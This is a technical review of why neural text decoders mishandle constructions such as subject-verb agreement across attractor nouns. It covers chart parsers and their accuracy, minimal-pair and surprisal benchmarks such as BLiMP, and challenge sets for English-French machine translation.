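# Syntactic generalisation failures in neural text decoders, and whether explicit syntactic structure helps

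## What a text decoder and a parser each do with a sentence

In neural language models and translation systems, the decoder is the component that writes text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A parser takes a whole sentence and returns its grammatical structure, such as which words form a phrase and which noun is the subject of which verb. Decoders have repeatedly made errors on certain constructions whose structure a parser recovers. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to find out why, and whether giving the decoder explicit structure would help.

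*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to show why subject-verb agreement is hard for a system that treats a sentence as a row of words. The verb is plural because "keys" is plural, but the noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular. The paper calls a noun an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

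### Writing the sentence from left to right

At each step a decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens already there. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these step-by-step values is the probability of the whole sentence. Treating each word as one token:

p(sentence) = p(The) × p(keys | The) × p(to | The keys) × … × p(table | The keys to the cabinet are on the)

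The chain rule is exact for any distribution over sentences, so working from left to right does not in itself rule out any grammatical pattern. Whether the decoder captures a pattern depends on how well the network estimates each factor. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens) over a large body of text. This objective has no explicit term for subjects or phrases. Any cue that helps to predict the next word lowers the loss, including "agree with the most recent noun", which often works but gives "is" instead of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

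Greedy decoding turns the model's probabilities into text by taking the most probable token at every step and never going back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "are" 0.35. Greedy decoding writes "is". Beam search keeps several unfinished versions, extends each by one token, and retains those with the highest product of token probabilities. If the best continuation after "is" has probability 0.1, while "on" has 0.2 after "are", a beam of width two ranks the plural version first, with 0.07 against 0.04. Beam search can correct the error only if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability. If the ungrammatical version has the higher total, a wider beam will find it more reliably.

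In translation, an encoder first turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder predicts each new word from those vectors and the words it has already produced. It still has to choose between "is" and "are" at the same point.

### Parsing the finished sentence

A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases. In bracket form, with S for sentence and NP, PP and VP for noun, prepositional and verb phrases, the example comes out as:

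```
(S (NP (NP The keys) (PP to (NP the cabinet)))
   (VP are (PP on (NP the table))))
```

A dependency graph links words directly. In the example, a link labelled *nsubj* (nominal subject) connects "keys" to "are", and no link joins "cabinet" to the verb. As Linzen and colleagues point out, finding the right verb form is then straightforward. One follows the link and checks whether the noun is plural.

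A chart parser is one common way to produce the tree. One example is the Neural Berkeley Parser, from *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018). It numbers the gaps between words from 0, before "The", to 9, after "table". A neural network then computes a score s(i, j, l) for every stretch from gap i to gap j and every label l, which is high if the stretch looks like a phrase of that type. The score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its phrases, and the parser returns the tree with the highest score.

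Nine words already allow 45 stretches and 1,430 different binary trees, so the parser does not go through the trees one by one. It works upward from short stretches to long ones and stores the best analysis of each in a table, the chart:

best(i, j) = max over l of s(i, j, l) + max over k of [best(i, k) + best(k, j)]

Here k is the point at which the stretch splits in two. The time this takes grows with the cube of the sentence's length, according to *Concurrent Parsing of Constituency and Dependency* (2019). But the result is always a well-formed tree, and the best one under the network's scores.

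A flatter tree could attach "The keys", "to the cabinet" and the verb phrase separately to S. It would differ from the correct tree only in lacking the NP that runs from gap 0 to gap 5. Kitaev and Klein fix the score of a non-phrase at zero, so their parser scores the correct tree higher than the flat one exactly when s(0, 5, NP) is positive. During training, the correct tree has to score higher than every other tree by a margin that grows with the number of labelled stretches on which the two trees differ.

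These scores draw on words to both sides. Parsing researchers measure accuracy as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted phrases that are right) and recall (the share of true phrases found). When Kitaev and Klein stopped words from exchanging information over more than five positions, F1 on their development data fell from 93.15 to 81.65. Some of that loss arose because the network had been trained without the limit. Letting the words at the two ends of the sentence exchange information over any distance raised F1 to 89.82.

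### Lexical and structural generalisation

A decoder that writes "are" in the example may have used the sentence's structure, or its training text may have contained something very similar. Syntactic generalisation means handling syntax correctly when memorised word strings are not enough. General fluency is a poor guide to it. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) found that models with better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reliably score higher on grammatical tests.

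Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, distinguish lexical from structural generalisation. Lexical generalisation means using a word in a new position within a known structure. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Structural generalisation means handling a structure that did not appear in training. In one of their tests, prepositional phrases modify only objects during training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and only subjects afterwards ("The cake on the table burned"). The subject "the keys to the cabinet" has this same structure. Kitaev and Klein's parser mostly handles the change, but sequence decoders do not.

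### How reliable parsers are

Researchers usually test English parsers on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with hand-annotated trees. About 40,000 sentences are used for training and about 2,400 for testing. Kitaev and Klein reached 95.13 F1 in 2018. The parser that Tian, Song and colleagues (2020) built in *Improving Constituency Parsing with Span Attention* scored 96.40, which is still the highest score in the comparison by Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026) in *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*. Scores on this test seem to have nearly stopped improving.

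F1 somewhat overstates how well a parser has done. The flat tree for the cabinet sentence contains seven of the eight correct phrases and no wrong ones, giving an F1 of 93.3, but it is missing the full subject phrase. *Some Properties of Preposition and Subordinate Conjunction Attachments* cites a similar case from Manning and Carpenter, in which a parser can attach "with a telescope" to the wrong word in "saw the man with a telescope" and still score 100% precision and 80% recall. Parsers with equal scores can also produce different trees. In *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing*, Park, Huang and Jo (2026) trained six parsers that all scored about 95. Matched pairs, differing only in how they mark where a phrase begins, gave identical phrases for just 60 to 65% of test sentences.

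Park and colleagues found that the parser was less accurate on longer sentences and on phrases with more children. Accuracy fell from about 96 on sentences of up to ten tokens to about 92 on those of 41 or more, and from about 93 on phrases with two children to about 82 on those with five or more. When the parser missed a phrase, it usually got the boundaries wrong. It much less often found the right boundaries but gave the phrase the wrong label.

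Attachment is the classic difficulty for parsers. *Arc-swift* (2017) reports that, across three dependency parsers on the Penn Treebank, misplaced prepositional phrases made up about 14% of all errors and misplaced conjunctions another 4%. *Improving a Strong Neural Parser with Conjunction-Specific Features* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017) describes parsers as persistently wrong on coordination despite high overall accuracy. Both results predate the large pretrained encoders that raised parsing scores, so the error counts will be lower now.

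This probably matters less for agreement than the totals suggest. In "saw the man with a telescope", "with a telescope" could plausibly attach to either the verb or the noun. In the cabinet sentence, no verb precedes "to the cabinet", so the phrase can only attach to "keys". Even in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", where "in the hall" might describe either noun, the head of the subject is "keys" on both readings.

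Text unlike the training data is a more serious problem. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021) introduced a test set with 1,000 sentences each from dialogue, Reddit posts, court decisions, fiction and product reviews. In *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023, later revised to cover models up to 2024), Bai, Wu and colleagues trained parsers on the newspaper trees and tested them on both newspaper text and text unlike it. Some of their parsers were language models fine-tuned to write the tree as a string of brackets.

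| Parser | Type | Newspaper text (F1) | Average of the five other types (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPar | chart | 95.72 | 87.20 |
| SAPar | chart | 96.40 | 86.51 |
| GPT-2 | writes the tree token by token | 93.73 | 79.02 |
| LLaMA-7B | writes the tree token by token | 95.31 | 81.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | writes the tree token by token | 96.04 | 82.75 |

All of them score lower on unfamiliar text, but the chart parsers' scores fall less. Part of the difference comes from invalid trees, which have unmatched brackets or missing words. Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B produced them for 0.5% of newspaper sentences and 16.2% of legal ones, while the chart parser SEPar produced none. Later work has changed the out-of-domain score only slightly. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports a best average of 88.52 on the same five text types. Better encoders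 do not obviously solve the problem either. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) found that pretraining improved parsers on every type of text tested, but the relative gain was no larger on unfamiliar text.

New constructions can also make parsers less accurate, even when every word is familiar. Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing*, trained the dependency parser Stanza on artificially generated questions. When test questions resembled the training questions, Stanza got every link between content words right in 99.89% of them. On three test sets that combined familiar words in new ways, the share fell to 96.57%, 71.42% and 56.76%. A sequence model that translated the same questions into database queries scored 37.4%, 8.1% and 11.3% on those three sets, but its output was more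 complicated, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

The premise holds, with qualifications. Parsers are dependable on edited prose and on constructions with little attachment ambiguity, including the one in the cabinet sentence. They are much less dependable on long sentences, coordination and unfamiliar kinds of text.

### A finished sentence and an unfinished one

Even a perfect parser would be doing a different task from the decoder, because it receives all nine words and only has to label them, whereas the decoder has to choose a verb after only five. A chart parser will also return a tree for "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", very likely the same one, because its search always ends in some tree and it does not have to choose between "is" and "are". Parsing the sentence correctly is evidence that the structure can be recovered from the words, but weaker evidence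 that a program with that structure would write the right word.

Taking the finished sentence away from a parser gives some idea of what it is worth. Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing*, compared parsers on the English Penn Treebank:

| What the parser has to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence, chart search | 95.5 |
| Whole sentence, tree built left to right | 94.5 |
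| Only the words so far | 85.7 |
| The words so far and the next one | 90.9 |
| The words so far and the next two | 91.6 |

Building the tree from left to right lowers the parser's score by one point. Reading the sentence from left to right lowers it by almost nine more, and one word of lookahead recovers over half of that second loss. The strictly left-to-right parser used a different pretrained network (mGPT instead of XLM-RoBERTa), so direction may not explain the whole gap. But the same authors had already found this pattern in dependency parsing, where Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, measured an average deficit of 11.2 points over twelve languages.

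An ordinary decoder can also parse very well when it is given a complete sentence. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid fine-tuned BART-large, a standard encoder-decoder model, to write trees token by token, and it scored 96.24 on the Penn Treebank, within 0.2 of the best specialised parser. So producing output one token at a time does not by itself explain why decoders get syntax wrong.

Experiments still have to establish which constructions decoders fail on, what in their training or design is responsible, and whether the failures go away when a decoder can use explicit syntactic structure as it writes.

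## Minimal pairs and surprisal tests for English language models

Researchers usually find out which constructions a decoder gets wrong by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version that differs in one respect. They call the two sentences a minimal pair and the method targeted syntactic evaluation. The method needs no extra training because every language model already assigns probabilities to strings of words.

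Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.05 and "are" a probability of 0.02. Researchers often convert such values to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2:

surprisal(is) = −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.3 bits

surprisal(are) = −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.6 bits

The grammatical verb has the higher surprisal, so the model fails this item. The other 93% of the probability, spread over words like "were" and "in", does not affect the result.

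### Agreement across attractors

The method goes back to Linzen and colleagues, who took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory, to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. Its error rate was only 0.83%, but a network given only the common nouns, in their original order, had an error rate of only 4.2%. Most agreement in ordinary text is therefore easy to predict, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model has learned syntax.

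When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, it reached 17.6%. Even with a single attractor, the LSTM made errors on 25% of sentences whose relative clause lacked a word like "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", compared with 9.9% when such a word introduced the clause.

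This network was trained on the same task it was tested on. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and a much larger language model of the time made over five times as many errors on them as the specially trained network. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words does not provide enough signal to learn agreement. That conclusion was reasonable in 2016, but results from later models contradict it.

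Marvin and Linzen extended the method in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). They generated sentences from a small grammar, which let them place attractors inside particular kinds of phrase and clause. They also added tests of reflexive pronouns ("herself") and negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. They compared the probabilities of the two complete sentences, whereas the 2016 study had compared only those of the two verb forms.

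### BLiMP and the probability of whole sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied whole-sentence comparison to a much wider range of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into twelve phenomena. A program generates the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

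The results below are for an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia and for GPT-2-large, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 774 million parameters. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a network in which each position can use information directly from all earlier positions. The last column gives the accuracy of individual people.

| Phenomenon | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
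|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
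| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All twelve phenomena | | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" (the filler) stands for something missing later in the sentence (the gap). In "What did she find?", the gap is the object of "find". English does not allow a filler to be taken out of certain phrases, called islands. Binding rules determine which noun a pronoun can refer to.

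GPT-2 was close to human accuracy on agreement overall and well below it on islands and quantifiers. Even on agreement, it scored 22 points lower when an attractor came between the subject and verb, about the same as the LSTM's 20-point drop.

The 88.6% in the human column is how often individual crowd workers chose the intended sentence. Twenty workers each judged five pairs from every set, and their majority vote was right on 96.4% of pairs. The individual score includes lapses of attention, so GPT-2's higher score on reflexives is weak evidence that it knows more about them than English speakers do.

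A whole-sentence score also depends on words that have nothing to do with the rule. In the cabinet example, suppose the model gives "on the table" a probability of 0.001 after "is" and 0.004 after "are". Multiplying by the verb probabilities gives 0.00005 for the ungrammatical version and 0.00008 for the grammatical one, so the model passes even though it failed at the verb. Warstadt and colleagues compared the methods on the pairs where both could be used and found similar averages. However, Transformer-XL, another Transformer in their test, did much worse on agreement and binding with whole-sentence scoring, while GPT-2 did better on binding.

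Length is another possible confound, since every additional token lowers a sentence's probability. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair therefore contain the same number of vocabulary entries, but they may differ in number of tokens because models split many words into pieces.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) raises the more basic objection that the templates have low structural diversity and produce sentences with implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their program occasionally generates sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. That seems a fair answer on plausibility, but it does not address diversity. The pairs in a set share most of their structure, so a model may be able to get nearly all of them right with one shortcut.

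The filler-gap sets probably contain such a shortcut. The models mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence lacked a gap it needed (such as "Brett knew what many waiters find the book") and failed when it had a gap it should not have (such as "Brett knew that many waiters find"). A preference for "that" over "what" after "knew" would produce this pattern without any knowledge of gaps.

### Surprisal suites

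Hu and colleagues designed their tests to rule out shortcuts of this kind. Most of their items have four versions, and the comparison is between surprisals at the same words in different contexts. One filler-gap item looks like this:

- I know **that** our uncle grabbed **the food** in front of the guests.
- I know **what** our uncle grabbed **the food** in front of the guests. (ungrammatical)
- I know **that** our uncle grabbed **in front of** the guests. (ungrammatical)
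- I know **what** our uncle grabbed **in front of** the guests.

To pass, a model must assign "the food" higher surprisal after "what" than after "that". It must also assign "in front of" lower surprisal after "what" than after "that" when the phrase directly follows the verb. Giving "that" a higher probability than "what" in general does not help, because the test does not compare the probabilities of these two words.

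Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain why such comparisons reveal something about structure. Let w be a word that can only follow if the context C has some structural property X. Then the probability of w is approximately a product:

P(w | C) ≈ P(w | X, C) × P(X | C)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

surprisal(w | C) ≈ −log P(w | X, C) − log P(X | C)

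Their example is "The old man the walls", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, alongside "The old manned the walls", in which the verb is obvious. Once "man" is read as a verb, "the walls" is about equally likely in both sentences, so the first term hardly changes. A difference in surprisal at "the walls" then reflects the second term, how strongly the context led the model to expect a verb in that position. Because this argument depends on the first term being nearly equal, researchers keep the words within an item as similar as they can and average over 20 to 40 items.

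The 34 suites fall into six groups:

| Group | What a successful model should do |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Prefer "knows" after "The farmer near the clerks" and "know" after "The farmers near the clerk" |
| Licensing | Expect "any" after "No managers that respected the guard have had", but less so after "The managers that respected no guard have had" |
| Garden paths | Be surprised when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the likely one |
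| Gross syntactic expectation | Expect a second clause after "After the minister praised the building" |
| Centre embedding | Prefer "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" to the version with the verbs swapped |
| Long-distance dependencies | Connect fillers with gaps, as in the example above |

An item counts as correct only if all its inequalities hold. For agreement, the model must assign the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one for both the singular and the plural subject. The model with 0.05 for "is" and 0.02 for "are" therefore fails the cabinet item regardless of the probabilities it assigns after "The key to the cabinets", and a model that always prefers singular verbs fails every agreement item.

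A model must meet three conditions to pass a garden-path item. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", a reader first takes "kicked" as the main verb and has to revise at "found". Surprisal at "found" should be lower if "kicked" is replaced with "who was kicked", and also if it is replaced with "forgotten", which cannot be a main verb there. Adding "who was" should lower surprisal less with "forgotten" than with "kicked", because "forgotten" leaves little confusion to remove. For example, a model passes if its surprisal at "found" is 11 bits with "kicked", 7 with "who was kicked", 8 with "forgotten" and 6.5 with "who was forgotten". Adding "who was" then lowers surprisal by 4 bits with "kicked" and by 1.5 with "forgotten".

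The syntactic generalisation (SG) score is the percentage of items passed, averaged over the suites. Random guessing gives about 25%, so SG scores and BLiMP scores are not on the same scale.

Hu and colleagues trained four types of neural network on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text, and also tested five models trained by others. With the largest training set, the recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a parse tree as it predicts words, had a worse perplexity than the LSTM (69.6 against 57.1) but did better on the suites. Network type accounted for more of the variation in SG score than the amount of training data did. More data made little difference within most groups, although the models trained on a million tokens were poor at agreement. Licensing was difficult for nearly all the networks.

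When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 14 or 42 million tokens, its SG scores were about as high as those of the published GPT-2, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text. But their versions used the published model's vocabulary of word pieces, which came from that larger body of text. Versions trained on whole words still had good perplexity but much lower SG scores, so the tokenisation may have contributed more to the high scores than the Transformer design did.

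Warstadt and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about data. Their LSTM and Transformer-XL, each trained on about 100 million tokens, scored 69.8 and 69.6, while GPT-2, trained on around 8 billion, scored 81.5. Four sizes of GPT-2 trained on the same text scored about the same. The experiments were not matched, and the two studies cover different ranges of training data, so both could be right. Network type may matter a good deal when there is little text, while the amount of text may matter more when there are billions of tokens.

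The published GPT-2 already did well on several of the surprisal tests. Wilcox and colleagues report that it met one of the two subordinate-clause conditions in 95.7% of items and the other in all of them, and that it scored 85.7% on centre embedding. It did poorly on parasitic gaps, as in "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where one filler accounts for two gaps.

Models also appear to handle islands better under this kind of test than they did in BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues themselves thought that choosing between two sentences was a poor test of island knowledge, and recommended designs that vary the island and the gap separately. In slides summarising work published in 2024, Futrell (2026) reports that models learned sophisticated generalisations about filler-gap dependencies and islands from about as much language as a child hears, though they failed in some cases.

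### Results from 2025 and 2026

The broadest overview is *The Grammar of Transformers*, in which Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025. They conclude that Transformers handle agreement and parts of speech well, but are weaker and more variable on phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as binding and filler-gap dependencies.

The articles' methods differed so much that the reviewers used only BLiMP for their numerical comparison. In the studies that broke down their scores, the median model scored above 85% on each type of agreement and below 75% on binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, quantifiers and islands, among others. Filler-gap dependencies are in neither list, so the evidence for a weakness there is less direct. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training text, which supports the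 view that the amount of data matters when it varies over a wide enough range.

This is only partly a review of decoders. BERT, which reads the words on both sides instead of writing from left to right, accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. RoBERTa-large, one of those variants, was the best model in the breakdown by phenomenon and matched or beat people on most phenomena. Such models tended to score higher than decoders of the same size or with the same amount of training data. Also, 69% of the articles tested only English.

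*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Each pair starts from a sentence in Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated dependency graphs. A program follows the link from a verb to its subject and changes the number, person or gender of one word so that the two no longer agree.

The changed sentence in a minimal pair has to be ungrammatical, but the same change can leave a sentence grammatical in some languages. In the Dutch data, a verb after a plural subject is plural about 99% of the time. In Turkish it is plural only 16% of the time, because marking it is optional, so a test that counted the singular as an error would penalise models for accepting a grammatical sentence. Jumelet and colleagues therefore used these frequencies to filter the pairs. Across 42 models, accuracy depended strongly on the model's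 size and on how common the language was in its training data. Since the benchmark covers only agreement, it cannot show whether the weaknesses found in English, such as those with islands, exist in other languages.

White and Arase (2026) report the most detailed recent scores for English in *FreqBLiMP*. They tested seven base models (models trained only to predict text) from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, which averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP pairs. GPT-2 scored 81.5% in 2019. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports scores between 74% and 80% for all its models, including GPT-2. By this measure, decoders many times larger than GPT-2 show no visible improvement over it. Neither study gives comparable scores for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

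The newer models probably do know more grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes tests of 25 models with probes, simple classifiers that try to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using a model's internal activity. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the BLiMP sets for the tiny Pythia-14m and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. These results suggest that comparing sentence probabilities misses part of what larger models have learned. They don't prove that larger models write more grammatically, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses when it writes.

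### Rare words

White and Arase mainly wanted to find out whether models have learned grammatical rules or just familiar wording. They regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets three times, once each with common, rare and very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones less than once in 6 million.

Very rare words made sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They also raised the share of extracted pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, that never occurred in a large corpus of American English, from 9.3% in the original BLiMP to 86.3%. Average accuracy was still 76.0%, so familiar word combinations explain little of the models' success.

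The losses were concentrated in pairs that depend on knowing a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" does not normally take an object. Accuracy fell by 14.1 points on one set of such passives. Tokenisation does not seem to have caused the overall decline, which remained when the researchers compared items with equal numbers of tokens.

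On agreement with a distracting noun in a relative clause, accuracy rose by 9.1 points, partly because common words can be ambiguous, as in "The man bags", where "bags" is also a noun. But accuracy started low. With common words, six base models chose the right sentence in only 65.5% of these pairs on average. The attractor problem of 2016 is therefore still visible in the sentence probabilities of much larger decoders, although ambiguous items may account for some of the errors.

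Three native speakers checked 720 of the pairs and had trouble with some of the same ones as the models. On the sets where the models' performance had declined, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they could decide fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' loss on these sets shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so some of the apparent weakness comes from unclear sentences. Comparing models with people is also complicated because the speakers could leave a pair undecided, while a model comparing two probabilities always gives an answer.

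### Asking for a judgement

A model that can follow instructions offers another way to run the test. One can ask whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". White and Arase did this separately for each sentence, and counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the acceptable one. These are the averages over their three word-frequency ranges:

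| Model | Sentence probability (%) | Yes/no question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 78.1 | 73.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, base | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2 | 87.2 |

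The small Gemma model is close to guessing on the question but does as well as the others on sentence probability, so a low score on the question may only mean that a model cannot handle it. The large models score higher on the question than on sentence probability. The gap is largest for the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B, at almost 30 points.

White and Arase suggest that after instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects the model's bias toward dialogue over isolated sentences. The same bias may affect results on MultiBLiMP, where Jumelet and colleagues found that post-training could lower accuracy. A lower score need not mean that a model has lost grammatical knowledge or that its replies have become less grammatical.

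### Judging and producing

These tests measure only whether a decoder ranks one string above another, so it can rank them correctly and still make many errors when it writes. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" 0.04, it passes the cabinet item. But if the next word is sampled from the model's probabilities, as is common in text generation, "is" will appear in four out of every nine cases where the model writes one of the two.

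Errors can also accumulate during generation, because a decoder continues from its own earlier choices, whereas a test item supplies a correct beginning. If each word had an independent 98% chance of being acceptable, a ten-word sentence would be error-free 82% of the time, and a forty-word sentence only 45% of the time.

Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) found such a gap experimentally in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* They built on research into "impossible" languages, which are versions of English altered in ways that no human language is thought to allow, for instance by shuffling the words or adding rules that depend on counting them. Kallini and colleagues had shown in *Mission* (2024) that models learn such languages less efficiently than ordinary English, taking longer to reach a given perplexity. They had not established which abilities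 suffer.

Janarthan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and tested them on BLiMP minimal pairs and on generation. Performance on BLiMP declined only gradually, and the size of the decline depended on how close together the alteration left words that help predict one another. Generation got much worse, with the models producing substantially fewer good sentences, particularly at longer lengths. Testing on minimal pairs alone would have missed most of this decline.

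This evidence is about small models and artificial languages, so it does not show that current decoders write ungrammatical English. Larger models may also be less affected. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that the difference between natural and impossible languages narrows as models grow, especially when the altered text still contains all the information needed to recover its meaning. Minimal pairs cannot test whether long sentences generated in these languages improve at the same rate.

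## Challenge sets for machine translation systems

A challenge set is a test set in which each item isolates one construction that a translation system may get wrong. Because the source sentence determines what the output should mean, researchers can check the translation a decoder writes as well as how it ranks two translations they supply. Some challenge sets rely on people to judge the output, some compare the probabilities of a correct and a corrupted translation, and some match the output against patterns written in advance.

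### Hand-written sentences with a yes-or-no question

For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences to test translation into French. Each contains a divergence, a point where the closest French translation has a different structure. Sometimes French marks a distinction that English leaves out, such as the gender of an adjective. In other cases a French verb arranges its subject and objects differently, or the English construction does not exist in French. The sentences cover 26 such problems. Nearly all the words in the sentences occur at least 100 times in the researchers' training data, so rare vocabulary explains few of the failures.

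One item works like this:

- Source: She promised her brother not to be **arrogant**.
- Correct translation: Elle a promis à son frère de ne pas être **arrogante**.
- Google Translate: Elle a promis à son frère de ne pas être **arrogant**.
- Question: Does the adjective agree correctly with its subject?
- Verdict: No.

The English adjective has only one form, but the French one is masculine or feminine. Here it describes the person who promises, so it has to be feminine. If "asked" replaces "promised", the adjective describes the brother and has to be masculine. All the systems translated the "asked" sentence correctly and failed all three sentences with "promised". A system that always wrote the masculine form would get the same results, so the correct answer is weak evidence that any of them identified whom the adjective describes.

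An ordinary constituency tree would not identify the understood subject of "to be arrogant" either, because "asked her brother not to be arrogant" and "promised her brother not to be arrogant" divide into the same phrases. A decoder also needs information about how the two verbs differ.

Three bilingual native speakers of French judged every output, and a translation passed if at least two of them answered yes. They could abstain if a translation avoided the construction. All three agreed on 89% of outputs.

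The table compares three systems. The phrase-based system, an older design, assembles translations from stored pairs of short phrases. The first neural system is a recurrent encoder-decoder with 172 million parameters, trained on the same 12.1 million sentence pairs as the phrase-based system. Google's neural system has many more layers and was trained on hundreds of times as much data.

| Construction | Items | Phrase-based (%) | Neural, same data (%) | Google, December 2016 (%) |
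|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a distracting noun | 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement with subjects joined by "and" | 12 | 17 | 92 | 75 |
| Agreement after "ask" and "promise" | 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Yes-no questions | 3 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Preposition left at the end ("the girl he was dancing with") | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reversed arguments ("Mary misses Jim") | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manner of movement ("swim across the river") | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
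| Generic passive ("Caviar is eaten with bread") | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 108 items | 108 | 31 | 53 | 68 |

The neural systems did well on "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", which poses the same problem as the cabinet sentence. The smaller neural system failed on prepositions at the end of a clause but Google's did not, so more data or a larger network probably helps there. Neither seems to have helped with reversed arguments. In French, the person who is missed is the subject of the verb *manquer à*, so "Mary sorely misses Jim" should become "Jim manque cruellement à Mary". Google's system produced "Mary manque cruellement à Jim", which is good French but means that Jim misses Mary.

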